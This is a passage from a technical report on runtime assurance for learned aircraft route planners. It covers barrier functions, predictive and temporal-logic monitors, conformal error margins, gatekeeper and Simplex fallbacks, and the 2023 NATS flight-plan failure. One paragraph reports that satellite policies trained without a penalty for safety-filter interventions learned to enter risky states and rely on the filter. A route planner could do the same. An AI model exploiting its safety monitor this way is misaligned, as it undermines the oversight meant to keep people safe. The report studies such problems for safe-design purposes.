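√(D² + 5.1²) − 5.1 = 5

which gives D = 8.7 miles.

A predictive monitor tests h along the forecast path, at every moment up to a time T ahead:

h(x(t + τ)) ≥ 0 for all τ from 0 to T

If T is five minutes and the aircraft is flying straight, the alarm sounds 42.5 miles from the centre. If the plan includes a turn away from the storm, so does the forecast path, and no alarm sounds. However, an error in the forecast can hide a violation or falsely predict one.

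A barrier condition limits how fast the margin may shrink. If ḣ is the rate of change of h, the condition is

ḣ ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The aircraft may approach quickly while the margin is large, but must slow its approach as the margin falls. At 450 knots, an aircraft flying directly at the storm closes by 0.125 miles per second, so ḣ = −0.125. With γ = 0.01 per second, the condition becomes

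0.125 ≤ 0.01 × h

so the barrier intervenes once the margin is under 12.5 miles, which is 17.5 miles from the centre. If the aircraft then follows the condition exactly, the margin shrinks as

h(t) = 12.5 × e^(−0.01t)

and never reaches zero. An airliner cannot slow to walking pace, but it can reduce its closing speed by turning. The table shows how far its heading must point away from the storm's centre at a constant 450 knots.

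| Margin | Highest closing speed | Smallest angle between heading and storm |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 miles | 450 knots | 0° |
| 10 miles | 360 knots | 37° |
| 6.25 miles | 225 knots | 60° |
| 1.25 miles | 45 knots | 84° |

A larger γ lets the aircraft come closer before the barrier acts. With γ = 0.02, intervention would begin at a margin of 6.25 miles.

The calculation leaves out the time a turn takes. At 30 degrees of bank and 450 knots, the heading changes by about 1.4 degrees a second. An aircraft that starts turning only when the margin reaches 12.5 miles breaks the barrier condition for about 26 seconds, while the margin falls to 9.5 miles. The aircraft is still far outside the storm limit, but the mathematical guarantee applies only if the condition always holds.

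Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, deal with this problem by building a barrier that accounts for how rolling and pitching gradually change the flight path. One of the methods they compare treats the quantity

h₂ = ḣ + γh

as a second margin and limits how fast that may shrink, so the turn begins earlier. Their controllers avoided another aircraft and stayed inside a geographical boundary in simulation. But their proof allows commands of any size. They note that simply capping the commands at what the aircraft can do, or relaxing the safety condition to fit the cap, loses the formal guarantee. They tuned the controllers to keep the commands reasonable and left a proof with limits on the commands to later work. Engineers have since put barrier functions on a real F-16, as *Safety Guardrails in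 the Sky* (2026) describes.

Most barrier controllers also respond only to the present state, not to the rest of the plan. Suppose the committed plan has the aircraft turn 90 degrees away from the storm, starting 12 miles from its centre. This plan is safe because the aircraft would never come closer than 7.9 miles, but the barrier with γ = 0.01 would intervene 5.5 miles before the planned turn. The predictive test is therefore better for checking the remaining plan. The barrier condition takes less computation and can protect the aircraft's present state when the forecast path is unreliable.

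Designers must also decide what happens when a test fails. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, used two methods on simulated satellites. Switching replaces the learned policy with a verified backup if the policy's predicted path would leave the safe region. Optimisation picks the command closest to the policy's own that still satisfies every barrier condition. The researchers used optimisation for most limits and switching for those they could not express as barrier conditions, such as total fuel use.

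Optimisation works well for steering commands, since a correction of a few degrees keeps the satellite on its task. It is less suitable for routes, because an adjusted route would have to go back through the plan checker, so returning to the committed plan is simpler.

When Hobbs and colleagues trained satellite policies with a safety filter and did not penalize them for triggering it, the policies learned to enter risky states and depend on the filter to correct them. Penalizing each intervention during training can prevent this. A route planner trained with its monitors switched on could learn the same behavior.

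### Setting the alarm threshold

ASTM distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. For the storm, the limit is 5 miles and the last safe point to turn is 8.7 miles away. If the monitor tests every 10 seconds, the aircraft can fly another 1.25 miles before the next test, which moves the threshold to about 10 miles. A six-minute-old weather report adds another mile if the storm's speed is uncertain by 10 knots. Designers have to include every delay in the threshold, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

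Each allowance makes late alarms less likely but false alarms more likely. A monitor that tests every 10 seconds and raises one false alarm per 1,000 tests would raise one about every 2.8 hours. Five such monitors, if their errors were independent, would produce one every 33 minutes. At that rate, an airline with 1,500 two-hour flights a day would have about 5,400 false alarms daily.

If errors were independent, requiring two failed tests in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm to one in a million, or one false alarm in about 116 days of continuous flight for each monitor. Real errors tend to persist (an iced-over sensor, for example, stays wrong), so the true improvement would be smaller. The second test also takes 10 seconds, during which the aircraft flies another 1.25 miles. To limit false alarms, He and Schumann tolerate short dropouts. One of their rules raises an alarm only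 if the aircraft is near the right edge of the runway and has pointed further right for more than 10 consecutive seconds.

A single threshold can also make control switch back and forth. If the planner loses control at 10 miles and regains it at 10.1, small position errors could trigger several switches a minute. A designer might return control to the planner only beyond 12 miles and after a minute without alarms. An additional rule from He and Schumann limits how often the system may switch between the same two components.

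*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, suggests that a higher rate of false warnings may be tolerable where safety matters more. This holds only if the response to a false alarm is harmless. Keeping a safe committed plan does little harm, but an unnecessary holding pattern uses fuel and may put the aircraft in the way of other traffic, so a monitor needs a stricter test before triggering one.

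### Rules about time

Many rules concern the order or timing of events, which a test of h at one moment cannot express. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. It adds the operators □, for "always", and ◇, for "eventually", to ordinary logic. Schirmer and colleagues quote a rule for a NASA experimental aircraft, which must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command:

□ (command = take-off → ◇[0,40] altitude ≥ 600)

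The same form works for clearances. A rule that the plan must match a new clearance within 60 seconds is

□ (new clearance → ◇[0,60] plan agrees with clearance)

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, also gives each rule a score, ρ, called its robustness. For an "always" rule, ρ is the smallest margin over the period. If the forecast path comes no closer than 7.9 miles to the storm and the limit is 5, then ρ = 2.9 miles. For an "eventually" rule, ρ is the largest margin, so an aircraft that must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds but climbs only to 570 scores −30 feet. A positive score means the aircraft satisfies the rule, and a falling score gives early warning of a violation.

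Some rules can't be monitored as written. "The aircraft shall always eventually return to its route" has no deadline, so a monitor can never detect a violation, because the aircraft might still return later. Adding a deadline solves this. Another rule, described by Schirmer and colleagues, makes the monitor start a separate timer for each new waypoint. Because the number of waypoints has no limit, the memory and computing time the monitor needs have no limit either. Capping the number of waypoints in a plan would fix that.

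The main benefit of writing a rule in a specialised language is that software can turn it into a monitor automatically. In one comparison, a rule that the altitude must rise after a climb command took six lines in such a language and 41 lines of handwritten pseudocode, which also had to manage memory and several processes running at once. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the tools are mostly academic, that no single language covers every kind of rule, and that few engineers learn these languages.

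A rule written in a formal language can still be wrong. Torens and colleagues print a specification for the maximum bearing error in the ADS-B test with the comparison reversed, so the alarm would sound when the error is within the limit. The program code printed as its translation also calculates the error with a different formula. These are probably slips in preparing an illustration, but they show why engineers should test a monitor with cases where it must sound an alarm and cases where it must not.

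### Allowing for errors in the forecast

A score for the next hour is only as good as the forecast behind it. Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate how much to subtract. The operator collects n past forecasts, compares each with what happened, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The allowance q is the error at position

(n + 1) × (1 − δ)

rounded up, where δ is the accepted chance that a new error will exceed q. With 99 past forecasts and δ = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. Suppose that it is 2 miles. The monitor subtracts it from the forecast score of 2.9 miles, and the plan passes with 0.9 to spare.

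The method does not require the errors to follow any particular distribution, but it does need enough data. With n past flights, δ can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a chance of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 flights. Torens and colleagues note that for air taxis in the strictest European category, catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No operator has enough comparable flights to show that it meets this limit with conformal prediction alone.

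A guarantee for each moment of a route does not guarantee the whole route at the same error rate. If a monitor makes 12 forecasts, one for every five minutes of the next hour, and accepts a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 60%. To keep the total at 5%, each forecast needs an error rate of δ = 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 past flights. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) instead applies the method to the score of a whole trajectory, so each past flight supplies one error, however many moments it covers.

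The guarantee also assumes that new flights resemble past ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, note that real settings often violate this assumption. They estimate how much more or less likely each kind of case is in actual use and weight the past errors accordingly, which requires some data from the new conditions. The 2025 paper on whole trajectories widens the allowance to cover a limited difference between past and present, but someone must decide how large that difference could be. An operator whose records come from summer flights would have little basis for choosing that number for the first flights in icy conditions.

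Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested such a monitor on a simulated F-16. They used PPO to train a policy to set the throttle, under a rule that airspeed must stay within a band around its target for the last seconds of each run. Ten times a second, the monitor predicted the next airspeed with a simple formula and added a conformal margin on either side. It then looked six steps ahead and chose a throttle setting for which even the worst speed in the predicted range satisfied the rule. If no setting did, it chose the one with the best score.

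Beirami and Islam compared the policy alone, the policy with a filter that only limits how fast the throttle can change, and the policy with the conformal monitor. The table gives the share of 20 runs that satisfied the rule at each level of difficulty.

| Conditions | Policy alone | With rate limit | With conformal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 5% speed band | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild stress, 4% band | 100% | 100% | 100% |
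| Moderate stress, 3% band | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong stress, 2% band | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The strong stress condition combined a changed aerodynamic model, a cap on the throttle, noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed. The monitor slowed the aircraft's response. In normal conditions, the speed took 6.3 seconds to settle after a change of target, compared with 2.3 seconds with the policy alone.

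The gain over the policy alone is probably real. The gain over the rate limit is 19 successful runs against 15, a difference that chance could easily produce. Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee under changed conditions, but their settings do not support that. They set δ to 0.30, so each one-step prediction could miss 30% of the time, and they calibrated the predictions on normal runs before testing them under stress. The 95% is a measured success rate, not a guaranteed one. The result also concerns control, in a simulation where only airspeed and engine power change. A route monitor would have to predict weather and traffic many minutes ahead, where errors are larger and there are fewer comparable past cases.

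### What ASTM and NASA require of a monitor

ASTM requires designers to work out the conditions in which the whole arrangement can protect the aircraft. They list the conditions covered by each recovery function, D_R, and by each monitor, D_M, and then calculate

D = (D_R1 ∪ D_R2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

The aircraft may use the unproven component only inside the set D. For example, a holding pattern works as a recovery only while the aircraft has fuel to hold. If it is the only recovery available near Chicago and the flight has no spare fuel, that part of the flight is outside D, even if every monitor is working.

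The formula can overstate coverage. It would count a point on the route as covered even if the monitor there detects storms and the only available recovery is for a lost radio link. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that revised the standard, gives a better test, which requires a monitor at each point to be able to detect the problem and trigger a suitable recovery. Designers should pair monitors with recoveries before combining the sets.

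Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the assurance level the task requires. If a wrong route could be catastrophic, those parts need the strictest level of evidence, even though the policy itself does not have it.

Brat and Pai recommend making a monitor simpler than the system it protects and as independent of it as possible. Conditions that disable the planner must not also disable the monitor, so the monitor, like the plan checker, needs its own source of weather data. They also recommend confirming that the conditions the monitor was designed for match those of actual flights. For example, a threshold tuned for cruise may be wrong for descent.

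The two documents differ on whether a good monitor makes a poorly understood component acceptable. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual evidence about how a component was built. This lets an operator use software that could never meet the traditional standards, and update it without repeating the whole approval. Brat and Pai still require assurance of the component, as a further defence against hazards that the monitor misses. They add that under F3269 itself, designers should not use monitoring to make up for poor design, and that nobody can tell whether a design is poor without some evidence about it.

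NASA's position is stronger because a monitor, like the plan checker, lets more unsafe routes through when the planner proposes more of them. Evidence about the policy therefore still matters even with a good monitor.

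## What happens when the planner does not return a safe route in time?

When a monitor shows that the rest of a route has become unsafe, the planner has to replace it while the aircraft keeps moving. Convergence means that the planner's computation reaches an acceptable plan, and in flight it must do so before a deadline. The planner can fail in four ways:

- It returns nothing by the deadline.
- It returns a route that the plan checker rejects.
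- It returns a route that starts from a place the aircraft has already left.
- It keeps returning different routes, so the aircraft never settles on one.

### Working out the deadline

Suppose the flight to Chicago is cruising at 450 knots when the authorities close an area 25 nautical miles straight ahead. The aircraft must stay at least 5 miles away from it, and the crew turns with 25 degrees of bank, which gives a turn radius of about 6.3 miles. If the edge of the area runs straight across the aircraft's path, a 90-degree turn carries the aircraft another 6.3 miles towards it. The turn must therefore start 11.3 miles from the edge. At 450 knots the aircraft covers 0.125 miles a second, so the crew has

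(25 − 5 − 6.3) / 0.125 ≈ 109 seconds

before it must start turning.

On its default grid, Luise and Lombardi's hybrid planner took 69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 32. If computing times followed a normal distribution, the chance of missing the deadline would be

P(T > 109) = 1 − Φ((109 − 69) / 32) ≈ 0.1

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. About one run in ten would be late. The full search, which averaged 146 seconds, would be late about two times in three.

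This is a rough estimate from only ten short trips. Much of the spread reflects differences between the trips, so a crew that repeated a late run on the same trip would probably get another late result. On five trips of 700 to 800 km, with a coarser grid, the fastest run took 196 seconds, so all five would have missed this deadline.

Other tasks take up some of the 109 seconds. If the operator needs 10 seconds to detect the closure, 10 to check the new route and 20 for the crew and the controller to agree on it, the planner has 69 seconds left. It would then be late about half the time.

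Earlier warning helps a great deal, because a crew that learned of the closure 50 miles away would have another 200 seconds. Planning in stages also helps. The hybrid planner averaged 7 seconds on the short trips with a grid of 21 points along the route, so a program could compute and store a coarse route first, then use the remaining time to look for a better one.

### Routes that arrive but are no use

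If a route is rejected after an average run of 69 seconds, the 40 seconds left are usually too few for another run. Repeating the run may not help even if there is time, because a frozen policy that always picks the most probable action gives the same route for the same input. The second attempt has to differ, for instance by drawing routes at random from the policy's probability distribution, as Groot and colleagues did, or by searching a wider corridor.

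Random routes do not pass or fail independently of each other. If storms block every path that the policy tends to propose, ten random routes will all fail. If each route had an independent 50% chance of passing, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of the ten passed.

A route can also be out of date by the time the planner returns it. During a 69-second computation the aircraft flies 8.6 miles, so a route that begins at its old position would start with a turn back. The planner should instead start the new route at a point further along the committed plan, such as the place where the turn must start. The aircraft joins the new route there if the computation finishes in time. Otherwise the aircraft has already passed that point, and the program has to discard the route. The checker should use the newest weather and traffic data, which may have changed since the planner started.

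A planner that keeps changing its route causes trouble even when every route is safe. Suppose the routes north and south of a storm differ by less than 1% in fuel. Each new wind report may change which one uses less, and an aircraft that always switched to that route could turn left, then right, then left again as it approached the storm. Every change would also need a new clearance.

To prevent this, the aircraft keeps its committed plan unless that plan becomes unsafe or a new one would save more than a set share of the remaining fuel burn, perhaps 3%. Close to the storm, the operator could allow changes only for safety.

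### Gatekeeper: no new route without a way out

Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, developed a method that deals with late and rejected routes together. Their program, gatekeeper, sits between the planner and the aircraft's controls. It accepts a new route only if a backup manoeuvre follows it, and otherwise leaves the committed plan in place. The method rests on a few definitions:

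- The safe set S contains every state that meets the limits. In the example, these are the positions at least 5 miles from the closed area.
- The backup set C is a part of S in which a known controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely, such as a holding circle.
- The nominal trajectory is the planner's proposal, starting at the present time t_k.
- A candidate trajectory follows the nominal trajectory until a switch time t_s, then flies a backup trajectory that reaches C within a time T_B.
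- A candidate is valid if it stays in S from t_k until t_s + T_B.

At each step, gatekeeper builds candidates with different switch times and tests them. In Agrawal and Panagou's version, it chooses the valid candidate closest to the planner's proposal. An earlier version chose the latest valid switch time.

Suppose the planner has found no way around the closed area and its latest proposal still runs straight ahead. The backup is a circle with a radius of 6.3 miles. If the aircraft starts circling after 100 seconds, when it is 12.5 miles from the area, it comes no closer than 6.2 miles, so that candidate is valid. If it starts circling after 110 seconds, it comes within 4.9 miles, so that candidate fails.

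If gatekeeper tests switch times 10 seconds apart, it commits to flying straight for 100 seconds and then circling. If a good route arrives within that time, it replaces this plan. Otherwise, the aircraft starts circling on schedule, without anyone having to notice that the planner is late.

The proof that the aircraft always stays in S has two parts. The first shows that a valid candidate keeps the aircraft in S forever, even though the check only covers the time up to t_s + T_B. Until then, the check has confirmed directly that the candidate is in S. After that, the aircraft is in C, which lies inside S, and the backup controller keeps it in C.

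The second part is a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds at the start and that each step preserves it:

1. At the start, the aircraft has a valid committed plan, which is safe for all later time.
2. Suppose the committed plan at step k is safe for all later time. At step k + 1, gatekeeper either finds a valid candidate or does not.
3. If it finds one, the new committed plan is safe for all later time, by the first part of the proof.
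4. If it finds none, the aircraft keeps the old plan, which was already safe for all later time.

The proof says nothing about the planner's quality. The planner could be a neural network, a conventional search or a program that has crashed. All of the weight falls on the assumptions:

- The aircraft has a valid plan at the start. A check before departure can supply one, but each plan must include a way out as well as a route.
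- The backup set stays safe indefinitely. A holding circle is safe only until the fuel runs low.
- The program knows the safe set, including any changes to come. An unexpected closure or a storm that grows faster than forecast can invalidate a plan after the aircraft has committed to it.
- The aircraft follows the committed plan. Agrawal and Panagou leave out disturbances such as gusts to keep the theory simple, though their earlier version handles them.
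- The check covers the whole path, and it finishes before the aircraft has moved far.

The Chicago example violates the assumption about the safe set. The aircraft had already committed to a plan through the area when it was closed, so the induction no longer guarantees the flight's safety after the closure. The aircraft can still avoid the area because it has room to turn. The program has to find and commit to a valid backup within 109 seconds, but testing one circle against one boundary takes far less computing than planning a route to Chicago.

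*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the aircraft follows its plan exactly. It surrounds each trajectory with a tube that allows for gusts and for uncertainty about how the aircraft responds. The guarantee requires a known limit on the disturbances, known ranges for the uncertain quantities and perfect knowledge of the aircraft's state. Ice or damage could take an aircraft outside those ranges.

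Agrawal and Panagou tested gatekeeper in a simulation of three aircraft flying in formation among 24 zones where a pursuer could reach them. The followers' backup plan was to join the leader's path, which a slower program had computed in about 13 seconds. The table compares gatekeeper with a controller based on barrier functions and with a program that optimised the whole trajectory.

| Method | Total computing time | Entered a forbidden zone? |
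|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | 3.6 s | No |
| Barrier functions | 9.5 s | Yes |
| Trajectory optimisation | 302.7 s | Yes |

The optimiser entered zones because it is not guaranteed to find a route that meets every limit. The test covered one scenario and ignored collisions between the aircraft.

### Adding fuel and other aircraft

An aircraft whose backup ends in a holding pattern can still run out of fuel. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) extends gatekeeper to handle a limited resource, such as fuel. The amount used, b, grows during the flight and resets only in certain places, called renewal sets. A candidate is now valid only if it stays in the known safe area, keeps b at or below a budget B, and ends in a renewal set.

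For an airliner, b could be the fuel burned and the renewal set a runway. Suppose the flight has 3,000 kg left, needs 600 kg to reach its alternate airport and must keep 1,800 kg in reserve. It can hold for

(3,000 − 600 − 1,800) / 40 = 15 minutes

at 40 kg a minute. The committed plan would then say when to leave the hold as well as where to hold.

Cherenson and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fixed-wing drone flying without satellite navigation. The drone's uncertainty about its position grew by 3 cm for every metre flown and reset when it detected a landmark. Because a fixed-wing drone cannot hover, its backup was to circle a landmark at a radius of 10 metres.

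When the drone was allowed 9 metres of position error, it could fly 300 metres between landmarks, and it reached its goal after several trips back to map more of the area. When it was allowed 5 metres, it could fly only 167 metres between landmarks. It never broke a limit, but it kept setting out and turning back, and never reached its goal.

The drone had no real fuel limit, so it could loop indefinitely. An airliner would run out of fuel, so its program needs a rule that ends the attempt, such as diverting after two failed tries. The method also assumes that the program knows how fast the resource runs down and that a renewal set, once found, stays available. Headwinds and closed runways break these assumptions.

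*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) extends the method to several aircraft. Each aircraft broadcasts its committed plan, and a candidate is valid only if it also keeps a minimum distance from the other aircraft's committed plans. The induction still holds because an aircraft that finds no valid candidate keeps following its committed plan, which the others have already allowed for.

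For this to work, messages must arrive without delay, and only one aircraft may plan at a time. Otherwise two aircraft could move into the same gap because each had checked its route against the other's old plan. If 32 drones each needed one second to plan, each would get a turn once every 32 seconds. The proof also treats computing time as negligible, which would be false for a planner that takes 69 seconds.

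In 100 random simulated flights among obstacles, a leader and two followers using this method never collided. Model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the next stretch of the path, avoided collisions in 68% of flights, and a barrier-function method did so in 22%. Aircraft using the first method strayed further from the intended formation than those using model predictive control, with an average error of 6.3 compared with 4.3.

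Vielmetti and colleagues also flew the manoeuvres five times with three small quadcopters, without a collision. They computed the paths beforehand because replanning on board was difficult. The flights show that real drones can follow such paths, but not whether the method can meet a deadline in the air.

Traffic around an airliner is less cooperative. A crew may turn to avoid weather or respond to a TCAS advisory without publishing a new plan first, and the guarantee between aircraft would then no longer hold.

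### Simplex and NASA's machine-checked proof

The Simplex architecture is an older form of the monitor-and-switch arrangement in ASTM's F3269. It hands control from the unproven controller to a trusted one only when a monitored condition fails, so it depends on switching early enough for the trusted controller to succeed. Gatekeeper instead finds a safe fallback before it adopts a plan.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows how switching to a trusted controller can come too late. A common rule lets the unproven controller continue as long as its predicted path stays safe for a fixed time. Suppose an aircraft is 10 miles from the closed area and the monitor checks its predicted path for the next 10 seconds. The aircraft will be 8.75 miles away by then, so the test passes. But even if it starts turning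 now, it will come within 3.7 miles, so the trusted controller can no longer keep it outside the 5-mile limit.

Looking 60 seconds ahead would fix this case, but Miller and colleagues point out that for any fixed look-ahead time, there can be a system that passes the point of no return even earlier. The switch should instead depend on a recoverable set R, which contains only safe states and which the aircraft never leaves under the trusted controller. The monitor lets the unproven controller act only if the next state will also be in R. The aircraft then stays in R by induction, because every action is either tested by the monitor or taken by the trusted controller. In the example, R ends 11.3 miles from the closed area for an aircraft flying straight at it.

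This rule can be too cautious because the unproven controller may be able to leave R and return safely. Miller and colleagues trained a second policy to decide when to switch, with a penalty for unsafe states large enough to outweigh any possible reward. With a discount factor of 0.995 and 400 steps, their formula makes the penalty about 1,500 times the largest reward for one step. The trained switch stayed safe in their test scenarios and often used the unproven controller over 50% more than the usual methods did. However, the mathematical guarantee applies only if training finds the best possible policy. Developers normally cannot confirm this for a neural network, so without further evidence a learned switch would be another unverified component.

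At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved general rules for Simplex in PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. Let S be the safety requirement, M the condition that the monitor tests at least every τ seconds, and H a condition that makes a handover safe. The system always satisfies S if designers can prove three things:

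1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or H.
2. While the unproven controller runs from a safe state under the monitor, S holds, and M or H holds as well.
3. From any state where H holds, the trusted controller maintains S for as long as it runs.

Designers can treat the unproven controller as a black box, apart from limits such as a maximum speed. For the trusted controller to hand control back to it, they also have to prove that M holds whenever that happens.

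One of their examples is a fixed-wing aircraft that an AI planner may steer anywhere inside a circle. When the monitor finds the aircraft outside the circle, the trusted controller turns it left until it faces the centre, then flies it straight there. The proof requires a warning zone around the circle with a width of at least

w = 2R + d

where R is the largest turn radius and d the distance the aircraft can fly between tests. At 450 knots, with a 6.3-mile turn radius and a test every 10 seconds, the zone must be about 13.9 miles wide.

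The formula uses two turn radii because the trusted controller always turns left. An aircraft flying along the edge with the circle on its right would first swing out by the full width of its turn. A controller that chose the better direction would need only about one radius, but would add another rule to prove.

The proof also showed how often the monitor must run, a requirement that designers could easily have missed. In an example where one drone follows another, the monitor must run at least once every (V_max − V_min)/A seconds, where A is the braking rate. For speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, that is every 5 seconds.

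A machine-checked proof applies only to the model it uses. In the circle example, that model has two dimensions and no wind. Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the difficulties of deploying such a system in industry.

Gatekeeper suits a planner that outputs whole routes better than Simplex does, because it needs an escape path only from the route being checked. Simplex needs a recoverable set that covers every state the aircraft might reach, and that set is easier to compute for a steering policy confined to a known area. An aircraft could use both, with gatekeeper checking each new route and Simplex protecting bank angle and speed.

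### A ladder of fallbacks

An airliner cannot stop in the air to wait for a safe route, because its wings need forward speed to produce lift. Some drones can hover, but only while the battery lasts. Designers therefore need several fallbacks, each with its own conditions. The aircraft could try them in the following order.

| Fallback | When it is unavailable |
|---|---|
| Continue on the committed plan | New weather, a closure, damage or high fuel use has made it unsafe, or the aircraft is near its end |
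| Join an alternate route that the operator checked before departure | The aircraft has passed the joining point, or the route fails a new check against present fuel and weather |
| Use a quick route from a simpler planner | Too little time remains, or no acceptable route exists |
| Turn back or hold | There is no room to turn, other traffic is in the way, damage limits the bank angle, or fuel is low |
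| Divert to the nearest suitable runway | The runway is out of range or closed, or the weather there is too bad |
| Let the crew or controller direct the aircraft | Nobody is on board or in radio contact, or they have no time to understand the problem |

Each fallback has its own deadline. In the closure example, the turn must start by 109 seconds. If the program waits for the main planner until 105 seconds, it has no time to try a simpler one, so it should stop waiting by about 90 seconds.

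The table lists automatic options first, so people are at the bottom, but the crew should hear about the problem much earlier. If the crew first learns of it after every automatic option has failed, the problem is at its hardest and they have the least time to solve it. The captain can intervene at any stage, using emergency authority if necessary.

A fallback can keep the aircraft safe for the moment but leave it unable to complete the flight. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars faulty commands that skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used too much fuel. A Simplex monitor that checked only for immediate dangers such as collisions detected none of the faults that made the trip impossible. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could finish the trip raised the success rate from 44% to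 73% over 108 runs. Similarly, an aircraft could hold clear of a storm until it can no longer reach any runway.

Losing all engine power removes most of the fallback options at once. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) uses a search program to plan landings for aircraft in this situation. Such an aircraft descends throughout its glide, so no holding pattern can serve as a backup set, and the only lasting safe state is on the ground. At an illustrative glide ratio of 17 to 1, an aircraft at 30,000 feet could cover about 84 nautical miles in still air. Every turn shortens that distance, so a late route may put the best runway out of reach.

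### One flight plan that stopped two systems

A series of fallbacks gives little protection if one fault can disable several of them. This happened on the ground on 28 August 2023, when the flight-plan processing system failed at NATS, the company that controls the UK's en-route air traffic. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris.

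The software needed to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point correctly, then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol's processing had added them later. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

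The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The software treated this as a critical error and, as designed, disconnected itself from the controllers' system to avoid passing on false data. The backup then received the same plan, made the same mistake and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, which protected against a fire or a power cut. But both ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so the separation did not protect against an input that the software could not handle.

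The fault had not appeared in more than 15 million earlier flight plans because none of them contained this combination. NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate waypoint codes, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left out that logic when it wrote the program. Neither company's tests caught the omission.

Retrying made recovery harder. The faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. This went on for about four hours, until the manufacturer's engineers explained how to move the plan out of the way. A planner on an aircraft could crash repeatedly in the same way if it restarted and reloaded the weather file that caused the first crash.

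The manual fallback worked, but staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 800 at busy times. Controllers still had up to four hours of stored flight data, which served much the same purpose as a committed plan. These data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height and route, so staff concentrated on updating flights already in the air. NATS estimated that it would need to restrict traffic after about two hours, however much data it had stored, because staff would not be able to enter changes fast enough.

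The restrictions kept departing flights on the ground, at one point allowing only 30 flights an hour, but they could not hold aircraft that had already taken off. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million, but the review found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure.

Stopping was a defensible response for a ground system, because most flights could wait at the gate. NATS argued that the software could not determine whether the problem was confined to one plan. Quarantining the plan also had a drawback, because later messages may amend earlier ones and depend on them. Asked by the panel, Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the designers should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had already stopped the main system. An aircraft in flight cannot respond to an error by stopping, so its designers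 have to decide in advance which inputs the backup will ignore.

A second copy of a learned planner would also be a poor backup, because the same frozen policy would normally propose the same unsafe route when given the same input. A different planner helps more, provided it reads weather and airspace data from another source. A backup turn depends on even less data, because flying it requires only the aircraft's position, heading, speed and bank angle, so a duplicate waypoint name cannot affect it. Checking that the turn is clear still requires terrain and traffic data, so designers should store the terrain data on board and check for traffic with a sensor that the planner does not use.

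## What can checking a planner's outputs establish, and what can it not?

The flight-plan software that failed at NATS had processed more than 15 million plans before the one from Los Angeles to Paris stopped it. That record was good evidence that failures were rare, but not that the software was correct. A learned planner whose plans keep passing the checker builds up the same kind of evidence.

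### Four claims about a planner

An engineer who calls a planner safe could mean any of four things.

| Claim | Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan claim | This plan meets these constraints under this model | A checker that tests every constraint along the whole path, with current data |
| Policy claim | Every plan from this policy does so, for a stated set of inputs | A proof that covers the whole set, or a test of every member if the set is finite |
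| Rate claim | The failure rate is below a stated bound | Many independent trials in the conditions of use, and a reliable way to recognise a failure |
| Operation claim | The whole operation is safe | An analysis of every hazard, with evidence for the planner, checker, monitors, fallbacks and people together |

For the flight to Chicago, a plan claim might be that an aircraft on the northern route will stay at least 5 miles from the storm and land with its fuel reserve, as long as the forecast error stays within a stated limit and the aircraft performs as its model predicts. A checker can prove this because it has only one fixed route to examine. An operator who checks every plan this way does not need the policy claim for safety, although knowing how often the planner will fail would still help.

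Checking 1,000 plans can show that each of them meets the requirements, but not that the planner will always produce plans that do, because the next flight may have a wind or weight unlike any of the others. If the next flights resemble the first 1,000, the checks are also evidence of how often the planner's plans will meet the requirements.

Plan claims and policy claims are mathematical and hold only within a model. The rate claim is statistical. If the trials are real flights, it needs no model of the aircraft, but it allows for some failures and does not predict which flights will fail. The operation claim needs both mathematical and statistical evidence.

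### Intent, correctness and innocuity

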